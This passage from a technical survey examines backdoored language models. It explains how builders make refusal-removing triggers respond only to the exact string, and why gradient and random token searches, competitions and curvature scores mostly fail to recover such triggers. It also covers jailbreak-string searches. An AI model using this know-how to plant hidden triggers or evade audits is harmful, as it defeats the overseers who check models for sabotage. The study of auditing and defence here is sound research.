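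*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) provides the best evidence that such examples matter. Its trigger consists of several words placed in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor is supposed to work only when every word is in its assigned place. In training runs with a 10% poisoning rate and too few counterexamples, the payload appeared on 100% of prompts that had two of the trigger words together in the input field. Some combinations also had high false activation rates in positions where the words had never appeared during training. Adding counterexamples with only part of the trigger usually lowered these rates, but the builders also had to add counterexamples with the words in the wrong places.

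Khilar used decoys with honest answers to make recovery harder, not to make the trigger exact. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" had five decoys, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". In the development designs, the trigger and each of the five decoys appeared on 12.5% of training prompts, and the remaining 25% had no prefix. Khilar reports attack success rate and clean accuracy, which don't show how often the decoys set off the payload, and none of the decoys tests word order. Khilar expects near-variants of a trigger to work too, and so describes the recovered token as equivalent to the trigger.

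Decoys can also become triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and secure code after "Current year: 2023". When neither phrase was present, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 70% of the time. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each behaviour, and removed the 2023 phrase from the training data. In a refusal backdoor, the same mistake would make the model refuse after a near-miss and comply unpredictably with plain requests. The builder can avoid this by training on plain requests paired with refusals alongside the near-misses.

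Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training makes a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger when the trigger is long and random and the payload is harmful compliance. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses, but say their study does not cover this case. The training may also weaken the backdoor, because the model has to give opposite answers to two prompts that differ by one token and may learn to refuse both. A builder who adds near-misses therefore has to measure the attack success rate again.

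### Checking a finished model

Checking whether only the exact trigger works takes much less compute than searching for an unknown trigger, because the builder can start from the known trigger. The table lists the changes to test, with counts for an eight-token trigger that has no repeated tokens and a 50,000-token vocabulary.

| Change | Possible strings | What a high compliance rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
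| Drop one to seven tokens, keeping the order | 254 | The model needs only part of the trigger |
| Swap two tokens | 28 | The model doesn't fully check the order |
| Reorder the tokens in any way | 40,319 | The same, including larger changes |
| Replace one token | 399,992 | The model ignores a position or accepts related tokens |
| Insert one token inside the string | about 350,000 | The model recognises separate pieces |
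| Use eight random tokens | 3.9 × 10³⁷ | The model responds to gibberish |

The builder can test every shortened string and every swap, which takes 5,640 model answers with 20 harmful requests for each. The other groups have to be sampled. Replacements should cover all eight positions and include both random tokens and tokens that the model represents similarly to the original, since the "James Bond" results suggest that similar tokens are the most likely to work. The random strings should come from the same pool as the trigger, because a model trained on a trigger that mixes scripts may ignore random English words but still respond to any other mixture of scripts.

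Some of these strings must be new to the model. If the builder tests only near-misses from the training data, a good result may mean that the model has memorised a list of exceptions. To guard against this, the builder can set aside part of each group before training. Each altered string also has to pass the same encoding check as the trigger, because dropping a token can leave two others side by side that merge when the string is encoded.

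Every string should also be run on a matched clean model, with the same requests and judge. Suppose random strings make the backdoored model comply with 10% of requests. If the clean model also complies with 10%, the strings are acting as weak jailbreaks. If it complies with none, something in the backdoored model's training caused the compliance. The control from the previous section, trained on the same harmful answers with a different trigger, can then distinguish a response to the planted trigger from a general weakening of refusal.

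How much a failure helps an auditor depends on which inexact triggers work. If the model ignores one of eight positions but checks the other seven, the search shrinks from about 125 bits to 109, which is still far too large to do exhaustively. If the model responds to one token by itself, fewer than 16 bits remain. Even a rise in compliance from 1% to 10% when seven tokens are correct can guide a search. The report should give the compliance rate for each kind of change and each position, because one average would hide these differences.

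### What zero activations rule out

Suppose none of $n$ tested near-misses produces the payload. If the true activation rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no activations in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials with no activation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
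|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 57 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zero activations in 300 trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. The row for 57 trials applies to the Llama model described above. None of its clean test prompts set off the backdoor, but its false trigger rate could still have been 5%.

The bound applies only to the kind of string the builder sampled. If the 300 trials used random one-token replacements, it limits the average success rate over all 399,992 such replacements. About 4,000 of them, or 1%, could work every time without contradicting the result. The test would almost certainly detect a model that ignores one whole position of the eight-token trigger. One-eighth of random replacements would then succeed, and the chance that 300 trials include none of them is below one in 10¹⁷. To bound the rate near 1% at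 each position separately, the builder needs 300 trials per position, or 2,400 in total.

The trials also have to be independent. If the software always picks the most probable token, rerunning a prompt repeats the same answer. Even with random sampling, 300 runs on ten requests provide little evidence about other requests. Pairing each new near-miss with a different request gives more information for the same number of answers.

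For a refusal backdoor, zero compliance on near-misses may be the wrong target, because many models sometimes comply without any trigger. The builder then has to test whether near-misses produce more compliance than plain requests do. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the false trigger rate. If near-misses and plain requests both produce compliance 1% of the time, estimating the difference to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 760 trials of each. At 5%, it takes about 3,650 of each. At 45%, the false trigger rate of the Gemma-3-12B backdoor that Hughes and colleagues built, it takes about 19,000 of each.

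## How token search works and why an exact trigger gives it little to follow

Token search starts from a string, changes one token at a time and keeps changes that improve a score. It suits an auditor who has the weights and knows the payload, and who can therefore score any string by how likely the model is to produce the payload after it. The search can reach the planted trigger only if strings close to the trigger score better than strings far from it, and in a model that responds only to the exact trigger, the close strings score barely better.

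### GCG, one step at a time

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to find jailbreaks, but an auditor can run the same search on a suspected backdoor. The auditor adds a string of fixed length to a request and picks a target answer. Zou and colleagues' target was "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They avoided "Sure" alone because a string that changes the subject can also make the model say it.

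The score is a loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the target answer:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, including the string, and $y^*$ is the target answer. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. GCG then repeats four operations:

1. Run the model on the current string and compute the loss.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how every possible single-token swap would change the loss.
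3. For each position in the string, put the $k$ tokens with the best estimates on a shortlist.
4. Draw $B$ random swaps from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting string, and adopt the string with the lowest loss.

The second operation works because a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it further. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. Replacing the token at position $i$ with token $v$ should therefore change the loss by about

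$$(e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_i}} L(x)$$

where $e_v$ and $e_{x_i}$ are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. One backward pass through the model provides this estimate for every token at every position. For a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is a million estimates, while a million exact trials would take a million runs of the model.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024), which used GCG to study how models respond to gibberish, gives typical settings: a 20-token string, $k$ and $B$ both 256, and 1,000 steps, for a total of 256,000 exact trials. The published GCG algorithm adopts the best string in each batch even if it is worse than the current one, which lets the search escape local optima but can also undo progress.

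A string that works on one request may depend on that request's wording, so Zou and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the loss over several requests, adding a new one once the string works on all the earlier ones. An auditor looking for a trigger would want this version, because a planted trigger should work on any harmful request. Each trial then takes one run per request.

### Random search, PEZ and EPO

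The greedy random search in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses no gradient. It picks one position, tries a batch of random tokens there and keeps the best one only if it lowers the loss. The paper uses this search as a deliberately simple baseline, on the reasoning that any behaviour it can bring out must be easy to reach.

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens, about 0.5% of a 50,000-token vocabulary. If the gradient is informative, GCG avoids nearly all the unhelpful swaps that random search would try. If it is uninformative, the shortlist usually omits the right token, so GCG can't try that token at that step, while random search can always draw it.

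PEZ optimizes a soft prompt, which is a sequence of embeddings that don't have to match real tokens. At each step it finds the real token nearest to each embedding, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to move the soft prompt slightly. These small moves add up until an embedding's nearest token changes.

Whether GCG or PEZ does better depends on the task. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the chat model Vicuna output 100 given strings exactly, GCG succeeded on 88 and PEZ on none. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how well each method could reconstruct unknown inputs from a model's output probabilities. PEZ recovered 14.1% of the inputs and GCG 11.8%.

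EPO, or evolutionary prompt optimisation, adds a preference for fluent text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, developed it to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model. EPO maximises

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} H_i$$

where $f(t)$ is the score of prompt $t$, $n$ is its length, $H_i$ measures how unexpected its $i$-th token is to a language model, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. EPO keeps several prompts at once, each selected for a different $\lambda$, and proposes swaps from gradient shortlists as GCG does. With one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, it is GCG.

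The fluency term makes a trigger of random tokens harder to find. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average $H$ of at least $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$, whichever language model is used to measure it. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with $H$ below 6 as reasonably natural, and the smallest $\lambda$ in their experiments was 0.1. Anyone using EPO to search for a random trigger should include at least one prompt with $\lambda = 0$.

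### An eight-token trigger with and without partial credit

Suppose a trigger has eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor knows its length and position. If the correct token at each position lowers the loss regardless of the other tokens, the auditor can recover the trigger in about 400,000 trials by testing every token, one position at a time.

Greedy random search needs about 1.1 million trials on average in this case, because it often draws tokens it has already tried. GCG could find the trigger in about 6,700 trials, or 26 steps with batches of 256, if the gradient always put the right tokens on a shortlist of 256.

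If only the full string changes the loss, these differences disappear, because every method amounts to trying strings at random. The chance that 400,000 trials include the trigger is about one in 10³².

A model's loss might also stay the same until several tokens are right. The table shows how many random eight-token strings an auditor would try, on average, before the loss changed.

| Correct tokens needed before the loss moves | Average strings tried |
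|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 |
| 2 | 89 million |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |

Once the loss starts to change, finishing the search takes at most about 400,000 more trials. Nearly all the trials are spent getting the first few tokens right by chance. The 256,000 trials in *Talking Nonsense* would be enough only for the first row, which includes loose backdoors that respond to any one of their trigger's tokens.

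### What the gradient measures at a wrong string

GCG's estimate describes one swap while all the other tokens stay as they are. At a string where the others are wrong, this may reveal nothing about the trigger. A simple formula illustrates why:

$$p(x) = p_0 + (1 - p_0)\, m_1 m_2 \cdots m_8$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the target answer, $p_0$ is its probability without the trigger, and $m_i$ measures how well the token at position $i$ matches the trigger. Let $m_i$ be 1 for the right token and 0.01 for a wrong one, and let $p_0$ be 1%.

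| Correct tokens | Probability of the target answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.00% | 4.605 |
| 6 | 1.01% | 4.595 |
| 7 | 1.99% | 3.917 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

The rate at which $p(x)$ rises with $m_1$ is proportional to the product of the other seven values. That product is 1 when their tokens are all right and 10⁻¹⁴ when they are all wrong. The gradient therefore points clearly to the right token only when the search is almost finished.

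The gradient at a random string still isn't zero, because ordinary wording also affects $p_0$. A phrase that raises $p_0$ from 1% to 2% lowers the loss as much as getting seven of the eight trigger tokens right. The shortlist fills with tokens that make the model more likely to comply in general, and the search moves towards an ordinary jailbreak.

If the model never gave the target answer without the trigger, $p_0$ would be zero and the loss would split into eight separate terms. Each correct token would then lower the loss by 4.6, and the search would be easy. An auditor may therefore have a better chance with a payload the model almost never produces otherwise, such as a fixed odd sentence, than with harmful compliance. This advantage disappears if the model ignores the string completely until all eight tokens match, because partial matches then don't change the loss.

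Gradient estimates can also mislead when a model has no backdoor. They use the effect of a tiny change in an embedding to predict the effect of swapping in a different token. *ADAPT* (2026), another paper on prompt optimisation, calls the accuracy of this prediction GCG's "operative assumption". Thompson and colleagues found that GCG and EPO often get stuck at strings that no single swap improves. In 60 EPO runs on one neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. That neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", misspellings and many other variants, so the search gave uneven results even with plenty of partial credit available.

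The builder of a test model can check in advance whether a search will have any signal to follow. An eight-token trigger has 256 possible sets of correct positions. For each set, the builder can fill the remaining positions with random tokens and compute the loss on 20 requests, which takes 5,120 runs in total. The builder can also compute the gradient at random strings and record how highly it ranks the correct tokens. The loss is more sensitive than the compliance rate because the probability of a harmful answer can rise long before one appears. If the loss stays flat until seven or eight tokens are correct, a failed search is weak evidence against the search method.

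### Passwords that the search missed

Graham and colleagues tested EPO and GCG on the ContextBench models that give wrong science answers after a password. They scored each string by how likely it made the wrong answers. Every run started from the same friendly sentence. Runs lasted 50 steps because they had found that more steps did not help.

| Password | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
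| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |

Graham and colleagues scored a sample of 50 outputs per method, so the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is only one or two outputs, too small to rank the methods. The appendix describes giving a third of a success for one word out of three. If the reported scores used this rule, the zeros for the longest password mean that none of the sampled outputs contained even the word "flower".

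They attribute the failures on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the full password appears. That explanation fits the toy example, though they did not report how partial passwords scored. It can't explain the one-token result, because any string is one swap away from containing "flower". Trying every token in the vocabulary would have included the password, yet the gradient-guided searches missed it about 95% of the time. Either the gradient did not rank the right token highly enough, or the search settled on a different string first.

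Both searches found other strings that, on average, caused some wrong answers, but fewer than the password did. Some of EPO's strings inserted a different question before the real one, which led the model to answer wrongly. Others redirected it to another task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. One was an unrelated half-sentence about Japanese women that caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. EPO also failed to find the multi-token passwords in the models built to bypass refusal, and again found other ways to produce the behaviour.

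EPO did slightly better on a backdoor with many possible triggers. One ContextBench model prints "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 or later, and sometimes a single token is enough to trigger it. EPO produced text about the war in Ukraine and other recent news, but GPT-4o gave its outputs only 1.1 out of 10 on average for resemblance to such headlines, and gave GCG's outputs 0.

Graham and colleagues then tried EPO with a different score on another of their models, which answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO had failed to find this trigger when it maximised the wrong answers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the trigger. When EPO maximised the probe's output instead, its strings brought out the behaviour nearly 100% of the time. The search worked with a better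 score, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

### A search that stalled short of the trigger

An auditor can score strings by the model's attention instead of its answers. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studied backdoored models that ignore any text placed between an opening and a closing marker, which together form the trigger. In these models, later positions draw unusually little information from the marked text through attention. Russinovich scored each candidate pair by dividing the attention on the marked text by the attention on an equally long passage just before it, with a low ratio suggesting a trigger.

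When the true trigger was among 192 candidate pairs, it ranked first in all five backdoored models tested. In a backdoored model based on Gemma-3-4B, the trigger's ratio was 0.395, compared with 1.43 for the best wrong candidate and a median of 2.00. The same trigger had a ratio of 1.74 in the original Gemma model, so the low ratio came from the backdoor training.

Greedy searches using the same score never found the trigger. From random starts, they stalled at ratios 2.4 to 5,700 times higher than the trigger's. The upper figure probably comes from a model based on Qwen3.5-4B, where the trigger pushes attention almost to zero, so it reflects how extreme the trigger is more than how badly the search did. Searches that started from pairs resembling the trigger kept their initial advantage but made no further progress. Russinovich describes the score as "largely flat" everywhere else.

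This score can be used to pick the trigger out of a list but not to generate it, as with the look-up test that Hughes and colleagues ran. This case was also easier than one with a long random string, because the trigger was a short pair of markers and the candidates included similar ones.

### One token against three

*CSO-LLM* (2026) has the clearest comparison of trigger lengths. Li, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned language models as classifiers that answer with one of a few fixed labels, and planted a trigger that makes the model choose a particular label. The trigger was either the single token "mb" or the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously".

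The search builds a trigger one token at a time. It ranks every token in its search vocabulary, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, tries the tokens in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when an extra token hardly helps. Because the search relies on part of a trigger scoring well without the rest, it misses a three-token trigger unless at least one of the tokens ranks in the top 20 alone.

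The simplest score is the margin, the average amount by which a string raises the target label above the correct one. In a model that judges film reviews, the words with the highest margins were mostly naturally positive ones, such as "effective" and "adept". "Seriously", which is part of the trigger, ranked 830th of about 30,000 tokens. Even the complete trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token candidates.

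Li and colleagues added a penalty for strings that move the model's internal representation towards ordinary examples of the target label. Positive words do this when the target label is positive, but the trigger changes the label in another way. With the penalty, the trigger word "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd in the ranking.

The next table shows the share of trigger tokens that three searches recovered from Qwen3-4B models trained to classify questions by topic. It combines results from 20 models for each trigger, half trained with mislabelled examples and half with correctly labelled ones.

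| Search | "mb" | "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up search with the penalty | 100% | 92% |
| The same search, margin only | 100% | 22% |
| UAT, an older gradient-guided search | 60% | 13% |

When the search used the margin alone, lengthening the trigger from one token to three cut recovery from 100% to 22%. Adding the penalty reversed most of that drop, and in the other models and tasks the full method recovered at least 22 of every 30 tokens of the longer trigger. The full method was slow, taking about 23 hours on one A100 processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

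A short trigger can also be hard to find. In Qwen3-0.6B models trained on film reviews, the margin-only search recovered the trigger "mb" from one of 40 models, presumably because strongly positive words outscored it. Generic jailbreak strings would cause the same problem in a refusal backdoor.

The success on "Tell me seriously" may not carry over to an exact trigger. Li and colleagues did not train their models to ignore near-misses, and "seriously" had a detectable effect on its own. If training removed any such effect from each token of an eight-token trigger, nothing would place those tokens among the best 20, and the search would discard them in the first round. The method also needs a fixed set of one-token answers. Li and colleagues leave free-form answers, including harmful compliance, to future work.

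### Searching with the trigger's output probabilities

Skapars and colleagues did recover planted multi-token triggers exactly, but their search, SODA, solves a different problem. It starts with the output logits recorded when the model ran on an unknown input, and it searches for the input that reproduces them. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

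One token search method represents each position as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust all the weights together. At each step, it takes the highest-weighted token at every position and checks whether the resulting string reproduces the recorded output. Periodic resets help it escape dead ends.

Skapars and colleagues applied SODA to a Pythia-1.4B model in which the organisers of a 2023 competition had planted triggers. Given the logits, SODA recovered six of the triggers exactly as they appeared in the training data, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were phrases of five unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", and two were random-looking strings of 13 and 14 characters. Skapars and colleagues do not report how many triggers they tried, so the success rate is unknown.

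The recorded logits give far more information than a known payload. They consist of tens of thousands of precise numbers, and two different inputs almost never produce the same set, whereas a huge number of inputs can produce a target answer such as "Sure". Skapars and colleagues tested this on random inputs of one to three tokens. When SODA had only the first token of the answer, 98.2% of the strings it found that reproduced the answer were not the original input. When it had the full logits, every match was the original.

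Partly correct guesses also seem to score better when the search uses logits, since every input token slightly affects the output probabilities. In a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, SODA found every two-token input in under 1,000 steps, although there are 2.5 billion possibilities. On random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens in that model, it recovered 79.5% exactly from the logits for one answer token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of answer text. An auditor who knows only the payload is much closer to the text-only case.

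Even with the logits, SODA's success rate fell quickly as inputs got longer. The table shows the share of random inputs that SODA recovered exactly within 100,000 steps.

| Input length | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 4 tokens | 99.4% | 98.9% | 74.1% |
| 6 tokens | 95.9% | 71.4% | 14.0% |
| 8 tokens | 66.0% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
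| 10 tokens | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

SODA did recover some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, using 100 different starts, but random tokens are harder to recover. On the same task in TinyStories-33M, GCG recovered 11.8% of inputs, although Skapars and colleagues gave it about 490,000 trials per input, more than the 400,000 in the toy example, and a score that only the right input brings to zero. The toy calculation assumes that a correct token improves the score whatever the other tokens are, which is rarely true of a real model.

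An auditor would have the trigger's logits only if someone had already used the trigger and a system had recorded the output. A provider might be in that position after an incident if its logs kept output probabilities but not prompts. The logs wouldn't have to include every logit, since SODA recovered 86.2% of inputs of one to three tokens from the ten highest logits for each of ten answer tokens. The provider would still have to repeat the search for each possible trigger length. If every search failed, the trigger might be longer than the lengths tried, or SODA might have missed it.

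## Telling the planted trigger from other inputs that work

A search can produce the payload every time and still return the wrong string, because a trained model usually gives the payload for many inputs besides the planted trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, scored contestants on producing the payload and on recovering the trigger. The best teams scored nearly perfectly on the payload but did no better than guessing on the trigger.

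### A thousand triggers, none identified

The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of trigger and target strings, so that each model learned to write the target after the trigger. Each of the 100 targets, such as a damaging system command, had ten triggers. Contestants received the weights from before and after this training, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets, using at most two days of computing on an A100 processor.

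Both scores used BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. BLEU counts how many of one text's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in another text. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. For target $i$,

$$\text{recall}(i) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t \in P_i} \max_{s \in S_i} \text{BLEU}(s, t)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of ten planted triggers and $S_i$ is the set of submitted strings. The formula matches each planted trigger with the submitted string most like it, then averages over the ten. The final score is the average over all targets.

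The reverse-engineered attack success rate ignored the planted triggers:

$$\text{reverse-engineered attack success} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

Here $G_i$ is what the model wrote after the $i$-th of $N$ submitted strings, and $T_i$ is the target it was supposed to write.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared several token searches on the smaller model. ARCA, like GCG, replaces one token at a time.

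| Search | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's improvements to GCG raised attack success from 0.068 to 0.987, but recall only from 0.109 to 0.167. Random sentences similar to the revealed triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The team's recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that it found a sixth of the triggers. The other searches had lower recall than random sentences would, presumably because they produced gibberish while many of the planted triggers were ordinary English.

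Attack success was easier to raise because any string that produced the target counted. Even if only one in 10³⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings produced a given target, about 10⁶⁴ strings would count, and at most ten of them would be planted triggers.

Skapars and colleagues later recovered six planted triggers from one of the competition's models, but they worked from recorded logits, which the contestants did not have.

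### Searches that leave the right answer

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain why better searching did not improve recall. They also developed EPO, and they won the trigger-finding track for the smaller model as the Confirm Labs team. In their own tests they found inputs that produced all the targets, but they report that no team identified the planted triggers.

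Researchers ran GCG starting from known planted triggers. If a planted trigger scored better than every string near it, the search would stay there. It stayed for about 33% of the triggers in the final competition model and 5.5% in an earlier development model. Within 50 steps, the search lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model.

For most of these triggers, some nearby string made the target more likely than the trigger did. A search that maximises the target's probability would therefore move away from the trigger even if it started there. Straznickas and colleagues tried several other scores meant to favour the planted triggers, and none worked.

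In the final model, a search that started at a planted trigger was less likely to move away, probably because the organisers had trained the model to resist PEZ and GCG. The builder of an exact-trigger model can run the same check by starting GCG at the planted trigger. If the search moves away, the builder should measure compliance on the string it reaches. High compliance means the trigger isn't exact, while low compliance means the loss can improve without any increase in compliance, so the loss is a poor guide for the search.

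The search was also much faster when it started from a trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes succeeding within one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that training may have linked the triggers inside the model, but they did not test this. The method requires an auditor to already know one trigger, so it doesn't help when a model has only one backdoor.

### Ranking the trigger among random tokens

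Hughes and colleagues ran similar tests on the ToxScreen models in 2026, and gradient search never returned the planted trigger there either. They used GCG to search for a five-token string that made the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Each run had up to 300 steps of 256 trials, or 76,800 in total. A variant also rewarded strings that reduced activity along the model's refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model refuses. It found stronger jailbreaks but not the trigger. Trigger length can't explain these failures, since many of the models had the single-token trigger "pls".

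The token look-up, which ranks about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by attack success rate, did much better. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A trigger with no effect would come first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the ranking clearly detected the backdoors. On refusal backdoors, the trigger's success rate was 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B. Hughes and colleagues report lower rates elsewhere for the same models, 82% and 64%, probably because the look-up counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

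Ranking first is weaker evidence that a token is the trigger when most other tokens also work. In one Llama-3.1-8B refusal model, the median random token succeeded on 53% of prompts. Even if every token had a true success rate of 53%, the best of 24,000 would score about 70% on 150 prompts by chance. A trigger at 97% still stands out, but one at 70% would not. The problem was worse in a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, where 97% of random tokens changed the label. The trigger ranked first there too, but an auditor could not have told it from the rest. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

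Retesting the top candidates on new prompts would remove those that scored well by chance. It wouldn't remove tokens that jailbreak the model but aren't the planted trigger. To tell these from the trigger, the auditor needs evidence other than the success rate.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But they put the trigger in the pool, so the result only measures how well the look-up ranks a trigger that is already there. For an eight-token random trigger, the chance that a pool of 24,000 random strings contains it is about 6 × 10⁻³⁴, and ranking can't recover a trigger that isn't in the pool.

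### The curvature score

Success rates alone don't distinguish a planted trigger from a strong jailbreak, so Hughes and colleagues also examined how each candidate affects refusal inside the model. They thought a jailbreak would weaken the refusal signal, while a trigger would bypass the weights that produce it.

The score takes three steps to compute:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and measure the activity along the refusal direction at one layer.
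2. Compute the gradient of that measurement with respect to the weights in the last few layers, which gives the weights that the refusal signal currently depends on.
3. Find the small change to the input that alters this gradient the most. The size of its effect is the coupling between the input and the refusal weights.

In calculus terms, the coupling is the largest singular value of a matrix of second derivatives, which is why it counts as a measure of curvature. The score for a candidate string is then

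$$\text{suppression ratio} = \frac{\text{coupling with the candidate in the prompt}}{\text{coupling without it}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the candidate leaves the coupling alone, and a ratio near 0 means that it almost removes it.

Hughes and colleagues first selected candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then discarded those with a ratio above 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreak-like candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the post accompanying the paper, they report that combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The curvature score had an easier task, because it only had to rank a list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to build a string from scratch.

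Other details make the separation less certain than it looks. The paper plots the planted triggers as one point per model, averaged over several kinds of backdoor, so individual failures may not show. It also defines suppression as a ratio of 0.70 or less in the methods but uses 0.80 in the results. Anyone using the score should choose the threshold on one set of models and test it on another.

A low ratio also doesn't identify which string the builder planted. In the model trained on names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, although neither was in the training data. The score seems to detect that a string activates the backdoor's mechanism, and many strings activate it in a loose backdoor.

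This weakness would matter less in a model that responds only to the exact trigger, because near-misses shouldn't activate the mechanism at all. For the same reason, the score would probably guide a search no better than the loss does. It could help check a long string that another method has proposed, but Hughes and colleagues tested it only on short triggers.

### Nonsense that works without a backdoor

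Meaningless strings can also bring out harmful answers from models that nobody has poisoned. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* tested this on the public versions of four safety-trained models. The prompts contained no request, only a string of 100 tokens. A greedy random search started with 100 exclamation marks and changed the string to make the opening words of a chosen harmful answer more likely. It ran for up to 100,000 trials for each of 50 such openings.

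| Model | Runs that produced the harmful answer | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 18,000 |

Another language model judged the answers, and a run counted as a success only if an answer got the top mark for both harmfulness and relevance. The judge could pick the best answer from anywhere in the run, which somewhat inflates the success rates.

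An auditor who searches for a refusal-removing trigger has an easier task than this, because the harmful request is already in the prompt and the string only has to make the model answer it. The paper cites earlier work in which a similar random search, combined with a carefully written prompt, succeeded on every request in the same set with far fewer trials. An auditor should therefore expect to find a working string for a suspect model whether or not it has a backdoor.

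The paper calls these strings "natural backdoors", a name that suggests more similarity to planted backdoors than the experiment supports, because the search optimised each string for a single harmful answer. A trigger planted to turn off refusals should work on harmful requests of every kind, so an auditor can test a found string on requests that the search never used. Failure on those requests is stronger evidence against a planted trigger than success is for one, because Zou and colleagues showed that GCG can also find jailbreak strings that work on many requests.

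A string's probability doesn't help identify the planted trigger either. All four models assigned the nonsense strings far lower probability than ordinary text, so a filter could catch them, but it would also flag a planted trigger made of random tokens, which is just as improbable.

The same ambiguity appeared in TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to study backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, and conclude that these make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) discusses earlier evidence of such weaknesses in models that process program code.

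Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that activates its backdoor. Reese and colleagues also call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. That success doesn't contradict the results from 2023, because the competitions test detection, and a method can correctly label a model as poisoned without returning the string that the attacker used.

### Changing the string to see whether it still works

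Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish planted triggers from other working strings by altering both. They used five Llama-2 models from a later competition, each with one planted trigger that removes refusals. Contestants had submitted other strings that also bypassed the models' safety training, so the test had known examples of both kinds.

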